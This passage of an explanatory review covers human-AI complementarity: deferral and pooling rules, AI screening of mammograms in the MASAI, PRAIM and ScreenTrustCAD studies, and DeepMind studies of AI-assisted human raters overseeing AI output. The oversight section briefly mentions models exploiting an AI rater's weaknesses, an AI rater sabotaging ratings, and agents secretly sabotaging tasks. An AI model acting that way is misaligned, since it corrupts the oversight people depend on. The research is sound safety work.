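But the AI alone was more accurate than the rule on all six, even at predicting rearrests, where the AI was only slightly better than the people. So none of the tests showed complementary team performance. In five of the six sets, people's answers correlated more strongly with one another's than with the AI's, so a second person often repeated the first one's mistake.

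The rule may still be useful where an organisation can't let an AI decide alone, because at least one person has always given the final answer independently. That is harder to guarantee when a reviewer can just click "approve". In fields that already require two experts, the rule also replaces some of the second expert's work.

The organisation can also choose which kind of error to avoid by changing the score at which the AI's answer counts as yes. If this threshold is so low that the AI flags nearly every mole as cancer, the team clears a mole only when both people consider it harmless. This misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms. If the threshold is so high that the AI flags almost nothing, the team flags a mole only when both people suspect cancer. On every task, at least one threshold produced both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the three-person vote.

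All six tests used answers that people had given without knowing about the rule. A tiebreaker who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree might take more care, or might guess which of them is right.

### Pooling diagnoses from doctors and language models

The two people and the AI in these tests answered yes or no, so any who were wrong on the same case gave the same wrong answer. When there are thousands of possible answers, they can be wrong in different ways. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used this to combine medical diagnoses in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*.

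The study used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise diagnosis, and 40,762 responses from physicians. Each response was a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers then asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

The method for pooling the lists has three steps:

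1. Software matches each diagnosis to a code in a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for the same disease count as one answer.
2. Each diagnosis gets a score of 1 divided by its rank, multiplied by a weight for whoever gave it. All physicians share one weight and each language model has its own, based on accuracy in a separate set of cases.
3. The scores for each diagnosis are added up, and the diagnosis with the highest total goes to the top of the team's list.

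Suppose a physician and two language models have equal weights, and a diagnosis earns 1 point for each first place and half a point for each second place. The physician's first choice is pneumonia, one model's is heart failure and the other's is asthma, but all three put a blood clot in the lung second. The clot scores 1.5 and the others score 1 each, so the team's first choice is a diagnosis that no member ranked first. Even a perfect selector would have missed it if limited to the three first choices.

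Four of the five language models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one physician to any of the models still improved its accuracy, and adding a model to one or more physicians nearly always improved theirs. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians improved accuracy more than adding another physician did. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little.

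Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to physicians and language models making different errors. The language model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34–54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30–38% of the time, usually in first place, and a group of five physicians listed it 55–65% of the time. When an individual physician missed the diagnosis, a language model listed it in 31–51% of cases.

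The members' wrong answers also tended to differ. When a physician and a language model were both wrong, they were less likely to share a first choice than two language models that were both wrong. The right diagnosis therefore collected points from several members, while the points for wrong diagnoses were spread over many diseases.

Zöller and colleagues consider the gains they measured an upper limit on what a clinic could expect, because the platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value and may have left out many simple ones. The models are also from 2023 and 2024. Adding a physician helped the weakest model most and the strongest least, so the benefit could be smaller with today's models. However, a physician who examines the patient can learn things that are not in a written case, and this study could not measure the effect of that extra information.

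### Why the order of combination can matter

Zöller and colleagues add up all the scores at once, so the order of the members doesn't matter. Many organisations instead combine opinions in stages. An assistant might reconcile their own estimate with the AI's before an expert sees the result. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) represents such a process as a tree in which each branching point combines two estimates.

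Suppose an expert values a house at $400,000, an assistant at $420,000 and an AI at $460,000, and each step takes the simple average of two figures.

| Order | First step | Final estimate | Weight of expert, assistant and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and assistant first, then the AI | $410,000 | $435,000 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| Assistant and AI first, then the expert | $440,000 | $420,000 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

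Combining the same three opinions with the same rule gives estimates $15,000 apart depending on the order, because the last opinion added gets half the weight. Adding the expert's opinion last gives the better estimate if the house sells for $425,000, but adding the AI's last is better if it sells for $440,000.

Ferrario proves that changing the weights at each step can cancel the effect of the order. With the expert last, the result is $435,000 if the first step weights the assistant at one-third and the AI at two-thirds, and the last step weights the expert at one-quarter. The order therefore matters when people split the difference at every step without considering how many opinions each figure already combines. An organisation that knows how accurate its members are can choose the overall weights first and then work out the weights for each step.

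Ferrario also tests teams against a stricter benchmark: the team's average loss must be lower than the perfect selector's. Under this benchmark, choosing between members' answers can never produce complementarity, because even the best choice on every case would only match the perfect selector.

Averaging can beat both members when they estimate a number, but not when they estimate the probability of a yes/no answer. If one person values a $430,000 house at $400,000 and another at $460,000, the average is exactly right. But if the right answer is yes and the members put its probability at 70% and 90%, any average is less accurate than the 90% estimate. To beat both members, a rule has to be able to give a more extreme probability than either of them. For example, multiplying the odds of two members who are each 80% sure gives a combined probability of 94%.

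### Letting the AI narrow the options

A rule can also divide the decision between the AI and the person. The AI removes the options it rates as poor, and the person has to choose from the rest, so they never have to decide whether to trust the AI.

If exactly one option is right, the team's accuracy is the chance that the shortlist contains it multiplied by the chance that the person then picks it. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time when choosing from all the options, and the AI's top choice is right 85% of the time. If a shortlist of three contains the right option 96% of the time, and the person picks it in 92% of those cases, the team is right 88.3% of the time, more often than either alone. A shorter list makes the person's choice easier but is more likely to leave out the right option.

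On a yes/no question, the list contains either one option, in which case the AI decides, or both, in which case the person decides. This is the same as deferral with a confidence threshold, so narrowing differs from deferral only when there are at least three options.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in a game where the player fights a wildfire on a grid of 100 forest tiles. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire may spread from the others. The aim is to save as many tiles as possible.

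An AI trained on the game scores every burning tile, and the software rescales the scores so that the best move gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The player can choose only tiles that score within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best one. This leaves essentially only the AI's top-scoring move at $\varepsilon = 0$ and allows any burning tile at $\varepsilon = 1$. The software also adds a small random amount to the scores of all moves except the best, which makes players' average results change gradually with $\varepsilon$. A search algorithm can then find a good margin without testing every possible value equally often.

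Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people, who played ten games each with various margins. The AI alone played much better than people alone. With the best margin, around 0.1, players' average reward was 29.65% better than that of people alone and 2.31% better than the AI's. The reward is based on how many tiles catch fire, so these figures show roughly how much less forest burned.

This is complementary team performance with an AI far stronger than the people. In the experiments on AI advice, teams usually fell short of that when the AI was much stronger. One plausible explanation is that the shortlist prevented players' worst moves but still let them improve on the AI when several moves looked almost equally good.

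However, the lead over the AI is small and could be overstated, because Straitouri and colleagues seem to have measured it on the same games they used to find the best margin. They describe the game as a toy example and say the method needs testing on real tasks. They also used the same margin throughout each game, although a wider one might work better when the AI's scores are less reliable.

A poor shortlist in the game means losing a few tiles, but in medicine the AI might remove the correct diagnosis, and a doctor who recognised the disease would be unable to choose it.

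## What have these arrangements achieved in breast cancer screening?

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 months to three years. Radiologists have to find the few who have cancer. Since 2021, three studies in Sweden and Germany have tested AI in the screening of more than 600,000 women, with decisions about their care depending on the result.

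### Double reading and its measures

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. In Germany, the two radiologists read independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Other programmes ask a third reader to settle disagreements.

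In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is a modest gain for twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

In screening studies, then, "the human alone" usually means two radiologists, so complementary team performance means outperforming that pair as well as the AI.

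Accuracy is of little use for judging breast cancer screening because fewer than 1 in 100 women screened have cancer. A program that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time. Researchers instead report the cancer detection rate, which is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, and the recall rate, which is the share of women called back for more tests. Most recalls are false positives, meaning that the woman does not have cancer.

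A higher detection rate isn't always better, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding these cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, especially low-grade ones.

Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these grew after the mammogram, but others were already visible on it. According to Lång and colleagues, 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier image. If a new way of reading mammograms finds more of the cancers that matter, fewer should turn up between screenings.

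Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. In the German programme, double reading found about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI is the largest randomised trial of AI in screening to have reported results. From April 2021 to December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to either AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI-supported group worked.

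A commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1–9, and two read those that scored 10. The developers had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10.

The radiologists could see the score before they opened the images. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but the software hid these marks until the radiologist had finished a first look. Roughly the top 1% of exams by score carried an extra flag, and the radiologists were told to recall the women with flagged exams unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

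The table combines these results with the final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
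| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI-supported group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the number of false positives hardly changed. The reading counts include consensus meetings, so the reduction didn't come from moving work to a later stage.

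The interval cancer result is weaker than some reports suggest. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes a 12% reduction, which is the difference between the two observed rates, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI-supported reading does not lead to over 20% more interval cancers than double reading, but it is still unclear whether it leads to fewer.

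About two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity comes from higher detection at screening, and only a third from fewer interval cancers. Based on the published rates, the AI-supported group had about 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93. If the AI-supported group had also had 93, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%, because finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity on its own.

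The two kinds of cancer together total about 420 in one group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. Some of that gap could be chance. The rest would be cancers that double reading missed and that hadn't caused symptoms by the end of the follow-up. Ordinary screening would have found some at a later visit, and others might never have caused trouble.

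The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, but the lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 20 mm (38 against 48). We would expect these differences if earlier detection were helping, but the numbers are small.

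### Which part of MASAI did the work?

The MASAI trial compared screening that used a package of AI-based measures with screening that used none of them. The AI determined how many people would read each mammogram, showed those readers a risk rating and marked suspicious spots. Readers also had an instruction to recall the riskiest cases.

We can still infer roughly what each part may have contributed. Sending most mammograms to one radiologist instead of two explains the saving in labour, but it can't easily explain the extra cancers detected. According to the meta-analysis, dropping the second reader would reduce detection by up to 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, yet detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000. The scores, marks and recall instruction probably account for the increase, though radiologists with less to read may also have read more carefully.

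The scores could have helped even without the marks, because of the low-prevalence effect. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly to make use of this effect. They expected readers to look harder at mammograms with high risk scores and raise fewer false alarms on those with low scores.

Readers would have expected cancer far more often on the high-risk list than on the others. In earlier studies of the same software, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that held in MASAI, about 1 in 13 women on the high-risk list had a cancer that the readers found, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 on the other lists.

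A reader who expects no cancers on the low-risk list may miss the ones that are there, with no second reader to catch them. The interval cancer result makes a large overall increase in missed cancers unlikely, but the AI-supported readers could still have missed more cancers among low-risk women if they missed fewer among high-risk women.

Radiologists also knew which group's mammograms they were reading, and knowing that they were testing an AI could have affected how carefully they read. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so that they couldn't choose it themselves.

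MASAI is strong evidence that the team did better than two radiologists. It doesn't establish complementary team performance, because the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, and the researchers didn't run the AI on the control group's mammograms.

One hint that people were adding something is that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in the AI's highest-risk group. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the existing 1,110. Most of those 400 women were probably healthy, so the radiologists spared many of them unnecessary tests. But some may have had cancer, and an AI working alone could use a stricter threshold for recall.

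### Decision referral

In MASAI, a person read every mammogram. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) had proposed giving the AI more responsibility through "decision referral". This is deferral with two cut-offs, much like CoDoC, and the radiologist doesn't see the AI's assessment of the cases it refers.

A simulation tested the arrangement on stored mammograms from the German screening programme. The table gives results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites whose images the developers had not used to build the AI.

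| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the radiologist on both measures, but the combination was better than either alone. The combination also correctly cleared 63% of all examinations without a radiologist.

The AI alone could not have matched the combination on both sensitivity and specificity at any single threshold, because a threshold loose enough to raise its sensitivity above 84.6% could not also raise its specificity above 91.3%. The combination therefore shows complementary team performance, at least in simulation and when the human alone is one radiologist.

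Real screening uses two radiologists, and we can't tell from this study whether decision referral would beat them. Leibig and colleagues included only cancers that double reading had found, so two radiologists would score 100% on this data by definition. The AI also got no credit for spotting cancers that both radiologists had missed, which is where it might help most, so the results may understate its performance, both alone and in the team.

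The simulation also assumed that people would accept all of the AI's confident answers. But in a clinic, Leibig and colleagues wanted radiologists to keep the final say, with a prefilled normal report for low scores and a warning for high ones. This would be AI-first review in the first case and human-first escalation in the second, rather than deferral.

### PRAIM

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, in which German screening sites tried this version. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Vara makes the software and also funded Leibig's simulation, and some of its employees worked on both studies.

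The software had two functions:

- **Normal triage.** The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations, 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. A radiologist still read them.
- **Safety net.** The radiologist read each mammogram first. If they called it unsuspicious but the AI found it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the location of the problem, and the radiologist could change their answer or keep it.

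Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the AI rated 3,959 examinations suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, because the software showed none when they had already marked the examination as suspicious. They accepted 1,077, a little under half. After further discussion, 541 of these women were called back for more tests, and 204 had cancer.

Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group. But nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for cancers among the women whose alerts were rejected two to three years later.

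They also write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, because each mammogram had a second reader who might have flagged the cancer. In Leibig's simulation, the other radiologist had found every cancer that the safety net caught.

#### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to open it in the AI software or in their usual viewer. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI software.

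The worklist showed the "normal" tags before the radiologist chose which viewer to use. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI software, then switched to the usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This put more of the difficult cases in the control group. The researchers learned about the habit only during data collection and had to change their analysis.

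The new analysis gave more weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, judging by who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The correction made a big difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
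| Women recalled, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After correction, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rate was about the same. Before correction, the gain in detection was less than half as large, and radiologists recalled 16% more women in the AI group.

The correction is sensible, and the result held up under several other methods. Eisemann and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a fake intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a sizeable bias. The correction also treats all examinations without a "normal" tag alike, so PRAIM understates the benefit of the AI if radiologists moved the most worrying of these to their usual viewer, and overstates it if they tended to keep them in the AI software.

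The mix of extra cancers in PRAIM was also less reassuring than in MASAI. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women and accounted for more than half of the increase. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Without figures for interval cancers, we can't tell how much of the increase is overdiagnosis.

PRAIM suggests that the team found more cancers than two radiologists without recalling more women, but its evidence is weaker than MASAI's. Neither study compared the team with the AI alone.

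#### Leaving the "normal" cases to the AI

PRAIM gives some idea of what radiologists contribute on mammograms that the AI classifies as normal with high confidence. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had this "normal" tag, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with about 7 in the AI group as a whole.

Eisemann and colleagues worked out what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. Radiologists would have done 57% fewer readings. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15% lower.

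This would be true deferral, with the AI deciding more than half of the cases alone. But the calculation uses the radiologists' answers on the remaining cases from when they were also reading the easy ones. Without the easy cases, the share of examinations they read that had a detected cancer would rise from about 6 to 16 per 1,000. With cancers less rare, radiologists might find more of them, but they might also recall more healthy women. Neither set of figures includes cancers among the "normal" examinations that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

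The 20 women whose cancers the radiologists found would also have received a clear result. A programme might accept missing those cancers in exchange for far fewer unnecessary recalls, but that choice depends on values as much as on accuracy.

### Replacing one of the two readers

Another way to save labour is to keep double reading and make the AI one of the readers. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested this at a Stockholm hospital in the ScreenTrustCAD study, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*.

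Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' answers. If any of them flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Because all three read every mammogram, the results show which cancers each combination of readers would have sent to that discussion.

| Who did the first reading | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
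| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| The AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

The AI's errors overlapped only partly with the radiologists'. The AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, and at least one radiologist flagged 23 that the AI hadn't. After one radiologist and the AI had read the mammograms, a second radiologist added only 8 more cancers.

One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). Eisemann and colleagues report that this combination also led to 4% fewer recalls. This fits the earlier finding with image classifiers that a person and an AI often outperform two people.

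The comparison with the AI alone doesn't by itself show that the radiologist adds something. The team discusses every case that either the AI or the radiologist flags, so it can't find fewer cancers than the AI or send fewer healthy women to the discussion. To show that the radiologist adds something, we'd have to lower the AI's threshold until it found 261 cancers alone. If it then produced more false alarms than the team did, the team would be better.

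The AI wasn't really alone in this study, either, because two radiologists discussed every case it flagged and decided not to recall most of those women. They recalled 1,716 of the 6,002 women whose cases went to discussion. They could also see the AI's scores and marks for every case, including those that only a radiologist had flagged, so the "two radiologists" in the table also had some help from the AI at this stage.

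ScreenTrustCAD also couldn't measure how many cancers all three readers missed, because women with a clear result had no further tests. It could compare the combinations of readers with one another but couldn't calculate their sensitivity.

Adding AI produced a much smaller gain in the Stockholm study than in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the software or the way radiologists used it could explain the difference. Radiologists in MASAI saw the AI's scores and marks while they were reading, whereas those in Stockholm saw them only in the discussion. The on-screen advice may therefore have contributed to the larger gain in MASAI, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

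### What stored images can and can't tell us

None of the three large studies let an AI decide by itself which women to recall, because a wrong decision could harm them. Comparisons with the AI alone therefore come from tests on stored mammograms.

The results depend heavily on which cancers the researchers count. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Leibig's AI had a sensitivity of 84.6%. But the NHS figure includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months after the mammogram, many of which may not have been visible at the time. Human readers also did much worse by this measure, with the first radiologist finding only 43.7% of the cancers.

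*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening*, a systematic review, includes six studies that measured how often AI alone misreads mammograms. Two counted only cancers found at screening, and four also counted interval cancers.

In contrast to Leibig's result, the NHS comparison found that Google's AI was clearly more sensitive than the first radiologist, with only slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). It flagged a quarter of the interval cancers that the readers had missed. In a simulation where it replaced the second reader, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. If the AI is that good, the remaining radiologist may not improve on it, and a comparison with human readers can't show whether they do.

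Simulations also rely on assumptions about what radiologists would do with the AI's findings. An AI that flags an interval cancer on a stored image would have helped the woman only if radiologists had agreed to recall her. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts they saw, and in MASAI they recalled fewer than four in ten of the women the AI rated most at risk. The gain in a clinic could therefore be much smaller than on stored images.

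The AI may also need adjusting when it moves to new equipment and new patients. When the NHS researchers ran Google's AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the data differed enough from the stored images that they had to reset its threshold. In any arrangement that uses a cut-off, such a shift changes how many cases go to a person and which cancers the AI misses.

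### The NHS trial

In November 2026, NHS England began recruiting for EDITH, a randomised trial of nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. Two specialists currently check each mammogram, and the trial will test whether one is enough for most images, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

EDITH might also help separate the effects of the parts that MASAI tested together. It has three groups, one with standard double reading and two with AI support. unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026) reports that in one AI group the AI rates images before the specialists read them, and in the other it checks them afterward. If so, the trial will directly compare triage with an alarm in randomly assigned women.

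However, press accounts of the trial's design disagree. dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer* says that in both AI groups, NHS experts first judge whether the likelihood of cancer is high or low, and that this decides whether one or two experts check the images. That would be an odd use of an AI meant to save reading time, so the report may wrongly attribute the software's role to the experts.

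In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel writes that the MASAI results confirm the role of AI-supported reading in the future of screening. That seems a reasonable conclusion about replacing some second readings. EDITH won't show whether the remaining reader is still needed, because at least one specialist will look at every image.

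## Do these arrangements help people judge the output of AI systems?

Doctors can check a radiologist's reading against a biopsy or a later scan. People who judge the output of AI systems often have no such definite check, yet AI developers depend on their judgements. In training, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. Raters also look for false or dangerous answers before release and watch for harmful behaviour after it. If raters approve false answers because they sound convincing, training can make the model more likely to produce them.

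Judging AI output gets harder as models write longer and more technical answers. Developers can use another AI as the rater, which is often cheaper and more accurate than a person. But an AI rater may have the same blind spots as the model it rates, and the model can learn during training to exploit the rater's weaknesses.

Amplified oversight means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that outperform them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this at Google DeepMind. In one, a rule divides the cases between human and AI raters, who work separately. In the other, an AI gives the human raters information to help them judge.

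They expect people to remain useful even if AI raters become more accurate overall. An AI can be better than people at a task in general but worse at some unexpected part of it. Human values change, so developers will still have to ask people what they want in new situations. An AI rater might also sabotage the ratings. The experiment provides evidence only on whether people can still correct an AI that is more accurate on average.

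### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The raters judged whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and their majority label counted as the correct answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted results, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that gave that verdict became its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, the AI's rating was "accurate" with a confidence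 of 0.61.

The 475 human raters were online workers who could search the web but had no special training in fact-checking. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had five or six human ratings, and the majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI. An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI's accuracy.

Jain and colleagues then applied a deferral rule. The AI's rating stood if its confidence was above 0.62, and the human vote decided the other 280 sentences. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences where its rating stood. On the other 280, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human vote there adds about 30 correct ratings and brings the team to 89.3%, achieving complementary team performance.

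### Evidence without a verdict

The AI was less accurate than people on the sentences it had handed over to them, so its help with those sentences could easily have made their judgments worse.

The researchers divided online workers into ten groups. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output:

- **Search results:** what the AI searched for and the pages it found.
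- **Evidence:** the quotations it had selected, word for word, with links.
- **Reasoning:** its explanation of what the evidence implied about each claim.
- **Verdict:** its rating of the sentence.
- **Confidence:** how sure it was of the verdict.

Eight groups saw different combinations of these. The ninth saw a debate, with one AI-generated argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

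Only the group that saw search results and evidence, with no reasoning or verdict, did significantly better than the group without help.

| What people saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

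The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy. People who saw the verdict did much better where the AI was right but much worse where it was wrong, which offset most of the gain. People who saw only the evidence gained eight points where the AI was right and did no worse where it was wrong.

One likely reason is that they had no verdict to copy, so they had to read the quotations and decide for themselves. The quotations can also help when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose the AI is checking a sentence about a bridge's opening date and quotes a page about a different bridge with a similar name. Someone who sees only the quotation has a chance to notice the mix-up, which they might miss if they saw the verdict and just accepted it.

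Search results alone made little difference (68.7%), though people spent the longest on the task with this display. The debate did not cause over-reliance, but people were no more accurate with it than without help (64.9%). This was a weak test of debate because the display had twice as much text as the next longest one and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

To find out what evidence could add to routing, the researchers repeated that condition with about six ratings per sentence. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the team's overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Routing was still essential, because people who rated every sentence with AI help did worse than the AI alone.

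### Testing the 91.3% result

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 0.62 threshold using the same 1,918 sentences on which they scored the team. A threshold chosen this way can look good partly by luck.

The gain probably isn't all luck, because the team beat the AI over a range of thresholds, and later groups of raters also outperformed the AI on the same 280 sentences. But the AI's ratings of those sentences never changed, so if it did unusually badly on them, every group of people would have looked good in comparison. A fair test would apply the threshold to new sentences.

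The raters behind the 91.3%, who had evidence, also worked later than the unassisted raters behind the 89.3%, and anyone who had taken part before could take part again. Practice made a large difference, as individual raters without AI help were right on 75.1% of all sentences in the first wave of experiments and 82.7% in the third.

With these more practised raters, the team scored 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. Practice alone could therefore account for about half of the two-point gain that seemed to come from evidence. It might account for more, because the third wave had fewer ratings per sentence and votes among fewer people tend to be less accurate.

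The ten-group comparison is more reliable because those groups worked at about the same time. People shown evidence did six points better than people given no help (p = 0.023), but this result is only moderately convincing because nine displays were compared with the same baseline. When the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy, the advantage was 3.5 points and not statistically significant.

By the third wave, evidence made no reliable difference. The full display, which included the verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Help that suits a beginner may therefore be useless or harmful once that person has had some practice.

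### More kinds of question

Checking single facts is only a small part of overseeing AI. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception in a conversation. More than 420 online workers and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered them. The weaker results don't come from a critic of the idea, since Rishub Jain directed this project too.

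This study dropped one dataset on which the AI was almost perfect. It set the routing thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and scored the team on the other 952, which avoids the threshold problem in the fact-checking study. The human majority vote was right on 49.9% of these 952 questions, the AI on 68.9% and the best routed team on 69.3%.

That is a gain of about four questions, three of which came from FACTS Search, a set of questions that people can answer by searching the web. The study was much too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

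On 8.9% of questions, the people were right and the AI was wrong. The AI's confidence did little to identify these questions, and on the deception tasks it did no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The accuracy of the majority vote rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%, or four more right answers out of 122. Individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right, compared with a statistically non-significant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong.

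In the other arrangement, called subtask delegation, the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people about those it was unsure of. It then combined all the answers into a final one. This helped with questions about long texts, but the final answer was wrong on all 17 deception questions in the test, although the majority vote of people without help had been right on 9. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI would write questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

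### Opportunity in safety tasks

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, another project that Jain led, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) adapted both kinds of help. They used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, mostly closer to safety work. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI agent had secretly sabotaged its task, whether a message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Other questions tested cultural knowledge or asked which of two replies a user had preferred.

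The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers. The most common answer among three people counted as the human answer. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the study's two main AI models, with people working without help.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
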